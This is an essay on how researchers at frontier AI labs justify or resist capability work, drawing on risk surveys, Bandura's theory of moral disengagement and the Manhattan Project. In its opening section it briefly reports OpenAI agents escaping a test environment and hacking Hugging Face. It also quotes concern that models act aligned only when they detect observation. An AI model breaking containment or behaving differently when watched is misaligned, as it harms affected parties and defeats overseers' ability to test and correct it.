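# How researchers inside frontier AI labs rationalize or resist continued capability work

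## What are AI lab staff asked to justify, and what do they believe about the danger?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The usual Western examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a pledge among researchers, adds xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some of these companies' employees, including heads of research teams, have said publicly that the technology they are developing could kill everyone. Most of them have kept their jobs. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) asked why people at the labs would build something they think could destroy the world.

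How much lab staff have to justify depends on how dangerous they think AI is and what they work on. A researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary has nothing to explain, while one who puts the risk at one in ten and works on making models more capable has a lot to explain. A colleague with the same estimate who works on ways to control those models falls somewhere in between.

### Capability work and safety work

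Capability work is research and engineering that makes AI models more powerful, such as designing better training methods or running the training itself. Safety work tries to make the models less dangerous. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define safety research by its purpose in their survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They describe it as research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", beyond whatever risk reduction comes from making the systems more capable. This definition implies that the two kinds of work overlap, because capability work can also reduce risk.

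Capability work and safety work overlap a great deal in practice. Researchers have trained language models to reason step by step in writing, a technique known as chain of thought, which made the models much better at hard problems and also let people read that reasoning. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, outsiders could follow what had happened by reading the agents' messages and written reasoning, as Thompson describes. Alignment methods also make models better products, because they make models follow instructions more reliably.

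Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions more closely most of the time. When such a model does stray, the consequences can be worse. Both companies also hope that stronger models will work out how to make their successors safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out that idea in a September 2026 blog post, in which he also called a race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured slowing down. The hope may turn out to be right, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep building. It also makes a job title a poor guide to whether someone is contributing to safety or capability.

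### What staff have said

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) and was not clearly on track to get one.

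Hubinger also wrote, in a passage that Manx Radio carried, that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about AI that uses its abilities to build a smarter version of itself. His 10 percent is therefore a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic's own work raises or lowers that probability, which matters more than the estimate itself to someone deciding whether to stay.

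Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a thread posted in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". He said this in one of the video testimonials that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected from current and former lab staff. The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters report on the testimonials under the title *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

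Some capability researchers talk the same way as safety specialists. An OpenAI researcher who works on getting more ability out of the same amount of training data, which is clearly capability work, wrote *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. The researcher is "extremely concerned" because models are getting better at recognising when people are testing or watching them, so a test increasingly shows only how a model behaves under observation. The researcher writes, "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not," and holds that slowing down, by itself, would not limit the long-term risk enough.

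These estimates measure different things. Hubinger's covers extinction within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 percent chance in 2025 that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that figure alongside a conditional prediction from Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, Christiano expects people to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die". Axios also suggests that people inside a lab can use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, which is probably true of many of these numbers. But that uncertainty does not make continuing much easier to defend, just as an engineer's uncertainty about the safety of a new plane would hardly be a reason to board passengers.

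### What surveys have found

Individual statements cannot show how common such views are. The longest-running surveys on the question are by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which polled researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023 it invited around 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15 percent) took part. Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, asked about extinction in several ways to see how much the wording affected the answers. Everyone received the first question below and one of the other three, chosen at random.

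| What the 2023 survey asked for | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that machines able to outdo human workers at every task turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" leads to the same result | 661 | 10% | 51% |
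| Probability that AI advances lead to the same result within a hundred years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was also 5 percent in 2016 and 2022. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Respondents split almost evenly on pace, with 35 percent saying slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity and 39 percent saying faster progress would. Seventy percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

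These figures date from October 2023, and AI has advanced a lot since then. Respondents at the time estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the 2023 round is the latest with published results.

The survey has also drawn criticism. AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community, and critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that questions framed this way promote the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond, but a weaker answer to the complaint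 about framing, because people who have hardly thought about a question may be the most likely to write down a small round number.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked in an open question what worried them most. Most did not name existential risk, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9 percent saw more risks than benefits. The fieldwork dates from the summer of 2024, and AI Impacts reports a response rate of 4 percent.

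The two surveys conflict less than they first appear to. People tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, so a researcher can write "misinformation" and still give extinction a one in twenty chance when asked for a number. In AI Impacts' own data, respondents also worried most about false information, which 86 percent thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh of eleven scenarios when Grace and colleagues ranked them by extreme concern.

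More recent work is narrower or covers something other than extinction. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them a greater than 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. Its examples of catastrophe include a financial loss above 100 billion dollars, which a severe cyberattack could cause without killing anyone. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*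 (November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. AI Impacts' 2023 question did not offer stopping as an option, so the two results do not establish a trend, though they are consistent with growing unease in the field.

None of these surveys drew a representative sample of lab staff. The AI Impacts respondents were published authors, many of them at universities. Seniority made little difference to their estimates of extremely bad outcomes, but that finding and Marks's claim that seniority makes a clear difference at the labs could both be true.

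### Who speaks, and who does not

The staff who talk publicly about extinction are a self-selected group, and self-selection can change survey results a lot. Before a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts extinction question. The average answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend. Lab employees who give filmed interviews to a safety nonprofit also choose to take part, as did the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

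Many of their colleagues do not share the fear. Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, complained that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In the 2023 survey, 42 percent of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance. Of those who answered a separate question, 55 percent attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. If views inside the labs are similar, a good part of the workforce considers its work reasonably safe and needs no special justification for continuing it.

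Staff who do think the danger is serious can respond in two ways that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation that is going wrong, and voice means objecting from within. Parents at a declining school, for example, can move their child elsewhere or complain to the head teacher. The parents who care most about the teaching are often the first to leave, and the school then loses the people who would have complained loudest, but a head teacher also listens harder to a parent who could leave. Coxon chose exit, although resigning with a published list of reasons is partly voice too. Hubinger and Marks used voice while keeping their jobs. Many people do neither. Some have concluded that their work does more good than harm, and others may be relying on what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, the ways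 people switch off self-condemnation while taking part in harm.

The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Posner (2026) draws the parallel in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, arguing that the scientists understood the risks better than anyone, saw the science moving faster than society's ability to set limits, and felt powerless to impose any. They also started out afraid of being second. Fear of a German bomb lay behind the 1939 letter in which Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to act. Their memos, petitions and committee reports let historians compare what the objectors asked for with what they got, but most of the equivalent papers at AI companies are still private. The two cases also differ in that the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime government programme to build a weapon meant to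 kill people, whereas AI labs are competing companies selling a commercial product, and nobody there intends the catastrophe their staff fear.

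## How do people keep doing work they would otherwise condemn?

Most people who do harmful work have a conscience that restrains them in the rest of their lives. A prison guard can help execute a man in the evening and be gentle with his own children the next morning. Bandura (1999) argued in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* that this is possible because moral standards restrain people only when something activates them. People have many ways of keeping a standard inactive while still sincerely holding it.

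If the same thing happens at AI labs, it could explain how someone who isn't callous can sincerely call a technology dangerous and still help build it. But this explanation applies only if the work is wrong, which many lab staff would dispute.

### How self-condemnation restrains people, and where it fails

Young children behave well mainly because other people reward and punish them. As they grow up, they adopt their own standards and take over much of the rewarding and punishing. They compare what they do with their standards and respect or condemn themselves accordingly. Bandura calls these reactions self-sanctions. They work mostly in advance. For example, an engineer who thinks about faking a safety test expects to despise herself for it, so she runs the test properly.

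Self-sanctions can also push people to act. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw fellow American soldiers killing villagers. He put his helicopter in the line of fire, told his gunner to shoot any American who tried to harm the survivors, and helped fly about a dozen of them to safety. He said he could not have turned his back on them.

An engineer whose company makes a product that injures people can avoid condemning herself in four ways. She can see the work as good, see the decision as somebody else's, doubt that the product hurts anyone, or blame the injured people for their injuries. Each of Bandura's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement works in one of these ways. In the table, the examples from nuclear power and tobacco are his, and the others are illustrations.

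| Point | Mechanism | What the person does | Example from technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conduct | Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose | A missile designer thinks of the job as keeping the peace |
| The conduct | Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a harmless name | The nuclear industry calls an explosion an "energetic disassembly" |
| The conduct | Advantageous comparison | Sets the harm beside something worse | A chemist points out that a competitor's pesticide kills more fish |
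| One's own agency | Displacement of responsibility | Treats the decision as an authority's | A programmer builds a page that tricks customers because management approved it |
| One's own agency | Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the responsibility over a group | An engineer writes one module of a surveillance system and feels no responsibility for the whole |
| The outcome | Disregarding or distorting consequences | Avoids, plays down or disputes the evidence of harm | A tobacco company disputes that nicotine is addictive |
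| The victims | Dehumanization | Thinks of the people harmed as less than fully human | A drone developer thinks of people on the ground only as targets |
| The victims | Attribution of blame | Holds the victims or the circumstances responsible | A car designer puts every crash death down to careless driving |

Bandura considers the three mechanisms that act on the conduct to be the most powerful set, because together they remove guilt and also let people take pride in doing harmful work well if they believe it serves a high purpose. That belief often rests on two judgments, first that harmless alternatives would not work, and then that the harm will prevent something worse, usually something an adversary would do. Bandura was writing about political violence, but people can reason the same way about any dangerous technology.

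Both steps depend on forecasts, and people forecast badly when they already know which answer they want. The seriousness of a threat should determine the response, but Bandura points out that preferring one response also distorts how serious the threat looks. Historical analogies can also mislead people. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked people how the United States should respond to a totalitarian threat against a small country. They favoured more intervention when the description recalled the appeasement of Nazi Germany at Munich than when it recalled Vietnam.

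A habit of calculation may not help either. In *Why Prioritize Personal Gain Over Principles?*, researchers at Zhejiang University found that people with a more calculative mindset were more morally disengaged, and that more disengaged people were more willing to make ethical compromises. This is only an association, and any decision about a risky technology requires some estimate of its harms and benefits.

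In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the best-known evidence on agency, an authority figure ordered participants to give another person electric shocks, which were fake, and said he took full responsibility. More participants obeyed when the authority was closer and more legitimate. Bandura notes that managers in real organisations rarely accept responsibility so openly. They tend to hint at what they want and avoid asking questions whose answers might incriminate them. Bandura's ideal functionary obeys out of a strong sense of duty to superiors, not mindlessly, but feels no responsibility for the effects of the work. In a technical job, this can easily look like professionalism.

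Dividing up the work has a similar effect. Bandura's examples of people who contributed to the harm from cigarettes include chemists who used ammonia to speed up the body's absorption of nicotine and biotechnologists who engineered a tobacco plant with twice the nicotine. Each had an interesting technical problem to solve. The American arms dealer Frank Terpil, who supplied torture equipment to the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, relied on a network of manufacturers, warehouse operators, licensing agents and shippers, most of whom ran respectable businesses.

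In 1975, Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested two of the mechanisms together, diffused responsibility and dehumanisation. Participants acted as supervisors and chose how strong an electric shock to give for poor performance, though the experimenters never delivered any shocks. Some supervisors chose alone and others as a group, and the experimenters described the people being punished in humanising, neutral or animal-like terms. Supervisors punished more harshly as a group than alone, and more harshly when the description was dehumanising. Combining the two raised the punishment sharply. Supervisors who were personally responsible for punishing humanised people rarely made excuses for it, and those who did make excuses punished more.

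In Milgram's experiments, most people refused to go on when they had to inflict the pain directly and could see its effects. That restraint is probably weak in AI development, whatever people's motives, because a catastrophe that has not happened has no visible victims. But the two mechanisms that act on the victims fit AI poorly. Extinction would also kill the staff and their families, so they can hardly dismiss the victims as lesser people.

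Bandura describes a gradual process in which people begin with acts that cause them some discomfort, get used to those, and then move on to worse ones. A guard at San Quentin prison in California, who strapped prisoners' legs to the chair at 126 executions, said that he used to think about the executions after he got home, but that later the thoughts went away, "and then, at last, it was just another job."

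### What researchers found in prisons, industries and offices

Execution teams are a good place to look for moral disengagement because their members kill people deliberately, at close range, as part of an ordinary job. Michael Osofsky began interviewing guards near Angola, the Louisiana state penitentiary, while he was still at school. He had done 246 interviews by the time he graduated from Stanford in 2003, according to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*. In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo compared three groups of penitentiary staff in three Southern states: execution teams, support teams who comforted the families of the victims and the condemned prisoner, and guards who took no part in executions. Staff rated how far they agreed with 19 statements, such as that the Bible requires vengeance for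 murder or that murderers have forfeited their right to life.

The execution teams scored highest for moral, economic and social justifications, for disowning responsibility and for dehumanising the prisoners. The support teams were closer to the executions than the uninvolved guards were, but they rejected moral disengagement more firmly. People's tasks on the day therefore seem to have mattered more than their closeness to the execution. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff* simplifies the result a little when it summarises it as disengagement that rises with closeness.

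Even so, in his encyclopedia entry *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura reports that the support teams became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, and he attributes the change to hearing victims' families describe the murders. This could be disengagement, or the teams could have learned something relevant about the crimes, and the scale does not distinguish between the two.

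The same entry describes how the prisons divided up the work of strapping the prisoner down. One member of the team secured the left leg, another the right leg, two more each secured an arm and the torso, and a fifth secured the head. One man said that it was up to judges and juries to decide and that he was there to do the job. Another was affected by his first execution but not by the next two or three, and he disliked the change. He said, "It affected me that it didn't affect me."

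Susan Ravenscroft, a specialist in business ethics, told La Nación that employees of arms and tobacco companies do the same when they disapprove of the business but tell themselves they only keep the books. Evidence from companies tends to come from documents, because firms are less willing than prisons to let psychologists interview staff about the harm they do. *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (White, Bandura and Bero, 2009) analysed internal papers and public statements about research from the tobacco, lead and vinyl chloride industries, and from industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. Each industry used all but one of the mechanisms of moral disengagement.

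Of these studies, this one is the closest to AI labs, because its documents concerned scientific research and what companies did with it. It is also the easiest to read too much into, because the researchers chose industries already known to have harmed people and knew how each case had ended. Someone using the same list to read a blameless company's documents would probably find worthy purposes, favourable comparisons and shared decisions too.

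Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, asked whether some people are more prone to disengage and whether that predicts how they behave at work. They wrote a questionnaire of eight statements, one for each mechanism, and tried it on 194 adults in Britain to check that it measured something distinct from related traits. Four further studies tested what the scores predicted, each accounting for other explanations such as manipulativeness, empathy, skill at moral reasoning or proneness to guilt.

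| People recruited | Behaviour measured | What the questionnaire added to the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 272 undergraduates | Their own reports, a month later, of cheating, lying and stealing | 3% of the differences between people |
| 304 MBA students | Whether, as a junior trader, they would send a client a fraudulent fax on their boss's orders (18% would) | Each extra point on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds by 2.15 |
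| 250 undergraduates | Whether, as a manager, they would make a subordinate pay for an error nobody could trace (11% would) | Each extra point multiplied the odds by 1.93 |
| 141 employees | Misconduct as rated by a supervisor and a coworker | 3% of the differences in supervisors' ratings and 10% in coworkers', beyond an older and longer questionnaire |

The fax study is the most relevant to technical staff, because the boss gave an order and the wrongdoing was part of the job. Most participants said they would not have sent the fax, but the choice was hypothetical and they risked nothing by refusing.

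Across the four studies, the questionnaire's correlation with unethical behaviour was 0.36 after correction for measurement error, so it accounts for roughly an eighth of the differences between people in that behaviour. That is respectable for a personality measure and higher than the 0.27 an earlier meta-analysis found for Machiavellianism, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Moore and colleagues also argue that a 3 percent improvement matters because 3 percent of the 2.9 trillion dollars that businesses worldwide were estimated to lose to fraud each year is 87 billion. That calculation doesn't work, because explaining 3 percent of the differences between people is not the same as accounting for 3 percent of the money lost.

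*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) combined the research on moral disengagement at work. More disengaged employees committed more misconduct, and the statistical pattern matched Bandura's account. These employees were less likely to notice a moral issue, judged it less severely and expected to feel less guilty. *Moral disengagement in youth* (Luo and Bussey, 2023), a review of 157 studies with 118,501 participants, found a similar link with bad behaviour among young people.

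Some of Ogunfowora and colleagues' findings fit Bandura's account less well. Morally disengaged employees felt more guilt and shame after misconduct, so the mechanisms seem better at helping people commit misconduct than at keeping them comfortable afterwards. These employees also performed worse at their tasks, whereas Bandura describes people who are good at such work and proud of it. They did less to help colleagues and the organisation beyond their duties. *Do ethics matter?*, another meta-analysis, reports a correlation of −0.34 between moral disengagement and this voluntary help. Disengaged employees were also more likely to want to leave, so a researcher who stays at an AI lab for ten years is not obviously more disengaged than one who is thinking of quitting.

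The workplace matters as well as the person. Abusive supervisors and office politics were strongly associated with disengagement, while ethical leadership and fair treatment did relatively little to prevent it. In *The suspension of morality in organisations*, Fida and colleagues (2024) treat disengagement as something that organisations do collectively, and the American opioid epidemic is one of their cases. In a theoretical model by Janardhanan, a clash between a job and a person's morals can lead to moral outrage instead of disengagement, depending on factors such as the person's self-interest, how serious the issue is and how ethical the organisation's leaders are.

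### Why this does not settle the case of AI

None of these studies examined AI developers, so applying their results to a frontier lab is an argument by analogy. Osofsky and his co-authors studied prison staff. Moore and colleagues studied mostly students, along with one group of employees from various trades. A lab has the hierarchy, teamwork and divided tasks that make disengagement easier, but so does nearly every large employer, including children's hospitals.

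Much of the evidence is also correlational. Execution teams may disengage because they kill people, or prisons may recruit their teams from guards who already believe in the death penalty, and comparing the groups cannot show which came first. The laboratory experiments are better evidence of cause, but they concern immediate pain to one person, which is very different from a small chance of disaster years later. Another weakness is the reliance on self-reports, which Moore and colleagues partly avoided by asking supervisors and coworkers, although the employees sent out the survey links and could choose which coworker to ask.

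For AI, a deeper difficulty is that the theory assumes the conduct is wrong. Moore and colleagues could safely assume this because they asked 29 people with management training, most of them business ethics academics, to rate how unethical various workplace behaviours were, and used only the seven that scored at least eight out of ten. These included falsifying receipts and damaging the employer's property. Informed people disagree about whether training a more powerful AI model is wrong at all, so nobody could draw up such a list for that work.

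Executions are closer to the AI case because they are lawful and people disagree about them in good faith. The questionnaire used in the prisons counts agreement with "an eye for an eye" as moral disengagement. A guard who has believed in retribution all his life therefore scores the same as one who adopted the belief to cope with taking part in executions, though only the second has disengaged from his moral standards.

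Dahl and Waltzer (2018) raise a related objection in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, their review of Bandura's book on the subject. They argue that people often break a principle because it conflicts with another. Someone who lies to save a life still cares about honesty. Their main example is Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked American surveillance secrets. He had to choose between loyalty and openness, and some people praised him as a hero of an open society while others condemned him as disloyal. An AI researcher who thinks her work is dangerous, but that leaving it to others would be more dangerous, may have the same kind of conflict.

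People can also disengage from defensible work. Neal and Cramer studied forensic psychologists deciding whether to take on contested legal work. They suggest that disengagement can ease guilt about harm that society accepts, and they allow that there may be compelling reasons to do the work. A more familiar example is a surgeon who keeps an emotional distance from patients during operations. Signs of disengagement at a lab would therefore be a reason to examine the arguments for the work more closely, but they would not prove those arguments wrong.

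### How to tell a reason from a rationalization

A rationalization is a justification that people use to protect a choice they have already made, and that they hold regardless of the evidence. It can be word for word the same as a good reason. "This work will save lives" is true of some vaccine research and was false of many weapons programmes, though the people involved may have been equally sincere. Because the wording can be identical, it makes more sense to look at how people use a justification. Bandura's account suggests three questions for doing so. These questions are rules of thumb with no validated scale behind them, and a reason can pass all three and still be mistaken. They apply equally to people who resign, who can also want to think well of themselves.

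One test of a justification is whether it names evidence that would end the work. A reason rests on facts, so someone who has one should be able to say which facts would change the decision. An engineer who keeps building a dam because surveyors found solid rock can say that she would stop if they found a fault line. The answer needs to be specific enough for someone else to check, and the evidence has to arrive in time to act on. "I would stop if it became clearly too dangerous" is a weak answer because the speaker decides what counts as clear. As Bandura warned, people's judgment of a threat tends to drift towards the option they already prefer.

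Asking researchers what evidence would make them stop can be unfair to those who have good reasons but have never had to spell them out. The question also works better for reasons based on predictions than for reasons based on duty. A doctor who treats wounded soldiers from both sides may be unable to name any evidence that would make her stop, but few people would say she is rationalizing.

One test of a justification is whether it changes when the facts change. Naming a condition for stopping is easy, so what people do once the condition is met is more informative. The San Quentin guard never decided to stop minding about executions, and someone whose standards slip a little every year may sincerely believe that they never changed. This makes written records useful, such as an old email in which someone explained why they joined and what would make them leave. When the facts do change,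 an honest person might stop, cut back, or explain why the new facts matter less than expected. It is a bad sign if the original reason lapses and a new one immediately replaces it to support the same conclusion. Historians have asked whether this happened with the Manhattan Project scientists who joined for fear of a German bomb and stayed after that fear had faded. A replacement reason can still be a good one, since people often have several reasons for what they do. One check is whether it would have been enough to make them join in the first place.

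Bandura observed that each side in a conflict sanctifies its own violence and condemns the other side's as barbarity. The remedy is to ask whether one would accept the same justification from a rival. Suppose a researcher says that her lab should build a dangerous system because she and her colleagues are careful people. Staff at a competing lab presumably think they are careful too. If she would not accept the argument from them, she needs to point to a difference that an outsider could verify, such as a record of delaying products that failed safety tests. Such differences do exist, just as a hospital and a drug dealer can both supply opioids without being morally alike.

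Some people pass this last test too easily, by excusing everyone. When an interviewer asked Terpil whether he had qualms about supplying Amin's torturers, he compared himself to the staff of Dow Chemical, which made napalm, and doubted that they felt any more responsible than he did. He was consistent, but he had also told the interviewer how he avoided thinking about the consequences: "You have to blank it off."

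## Why did Manhattan Project scientists carry on when the German threat faded?

Many Manhattan Project physicists, especially the refugees from Europe, joined mainly because they feared Germany might build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, intelligence officers had found that Germany had no serious bomb project. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the Americans kept working at full speed until their first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July. As far as historians know, only one scientist left because the German threat had gone.

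### The race with Germany

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the start. Scientists in Germany had been the first to split uranium atoms, and nobody outside the country knew what they would do with it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised early in 1939 that the discovery might make a bomb possible. He tried to put the idea out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease", he wrote in a passage quoted by The Independent. Then he read a German article that mentioned military uses.

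Over several months, Rotblat worked out a justification. He reasoned that Hitler would not dare to use a bomb if his enemies had one too. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, he described asking his old professor in Warsaw for advice. The professor declined to give any, but said he would not do such work himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat proposed bomb research to James Chadwick, the physicist he worked under in Liverpool.

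Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, explains that the Nazi leadership considered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb but decided against it in June 1942. The main reasons were that its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that other weapons needed the materials and workers. President Roosevelt had approved the American programme eight months earlier. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, opened in 1943, so its staff were never racing a German crash programme.

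In late 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos, which followed the armies into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got, found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large-scale atomic project. General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, was sure of this by about the start of December, according to the historian Stan Norris in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news to keep the scientists working, though some of it probably got out.

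Groves had never relied on the German threat to justify the work as much as the scientists had. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, cites the minutes of a May 1943 committee meeting where members already thought a Japanese fleet was the best first target, partly because the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to go off. In March 1945, Groves and the under-secretary of war discussed whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. By his own record, Groves said that backing out would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. They agreed that they would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat ended the race.

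Belfield argues that the scientists were wrong about the race, and that their main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. His second example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years and later learned it had four. He advises making sure a rival is really racing before joining a race, being careful when officials insist on secrecy, and not giving up an expert's power too easily.

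Readers of Belfield's essay raised some good objections. One called the argument hindsight, because nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb and the consequences of wrongly ruling it out would have been enormous. Belfield agrees that joining was arguably right at the time. Another reader pointed out that he drew his lessons from two cases of overestimated rivals and only briefly mentioned that people also underestimate them. American analysts, for example, expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build a bomb, and it took four. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale, not claiming that either mistake is more common. That is a fair answer, but he doesn't say how likely it is that his readers' own rival is imaginary. His figure of a decade is also a guess, since it depends on what the United States would have done in peacetime.

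A third reader pointed out that almost nobody at Los Alamos stopped, even though by the end of the war everyone there had good grounds to think the race was over. A mistake about a rival can explain why people start a project, but not why they stay after learning the truth. Belfield accepted the point and thought that stopping such a project is probably harder than never starting it.

### Rotblat's departure

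Rotblat came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with Chadwick's British team. He could see how much money and labour the Americans were putting into the project, and he doubted that Germany could match it during a war. He kept working because he could not rule out a German shortcut.

Rotblat described his departure in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, a long extract of which the Nuclear Museum publishes as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944, over dinner at the Chadwicks' house, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that he was betraying an ally. He also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. Towards the end of the year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their project. He asked to go home and sailed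 for Britain on Christmas Eve.

The security service made it hard for Rotblat to leave. Its officers had compiled a thick file accusing him of being a spy who planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, though he had Chadwick's permission and his reasons had nothing to do with the project. But the agents had also invented conversations and given them dates, so he could prove them false. The head of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

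In Hirschman's terms, Rotblat chose exit without voice, leaving the project without protesting. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, but he did not tell them that the German project had ended. Wellerstein points out that Rotblat did not explain his reasons publicly until his 1985 essay.

Rotblat heard several reasons for staying from other scientists, most often scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were willing to wait until the end of the war because they believed the bomb would save many American lives by defeating Japan quickly. A third group agreed the project should have stopped when the German threat ended, but feared that taking a stand would harm their careers. Rotblat regarded all three groups as scientists with a social conscience, and said they were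 a minority. In his view, most had no moral scruples about their work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

Rotblat's account is valuable testimony, but it is not a survey and gives no numbers. He could not discuss the question after he announced he was leaving, so he relied on earlier conversations and on much later ones, when his colleagues knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Having left on principle, he may also be too harsh on the people who stayed.

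Historians have also questioned parts of Rotblat's own story. His biographer Andrew Brown has argued that he was to some extent pushed out. Groves had made an exception to let Rotblat join the project after he refused to give up his Polish citizenship. In late 1944 the Americans and British were quarrelling over French scientists from the project's Canadian branch who wanted to visit their old chief, a known Communist, in Paris. According to Wellerstein, who heard Brown present the case, it suited Chadwick to remove foreigners from his team to avoid more trouble of this kind. Chadwick could also use Rotblat in Liverpool, where he wanted someone to revive the physics department. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) calls the departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" but "no less noble".

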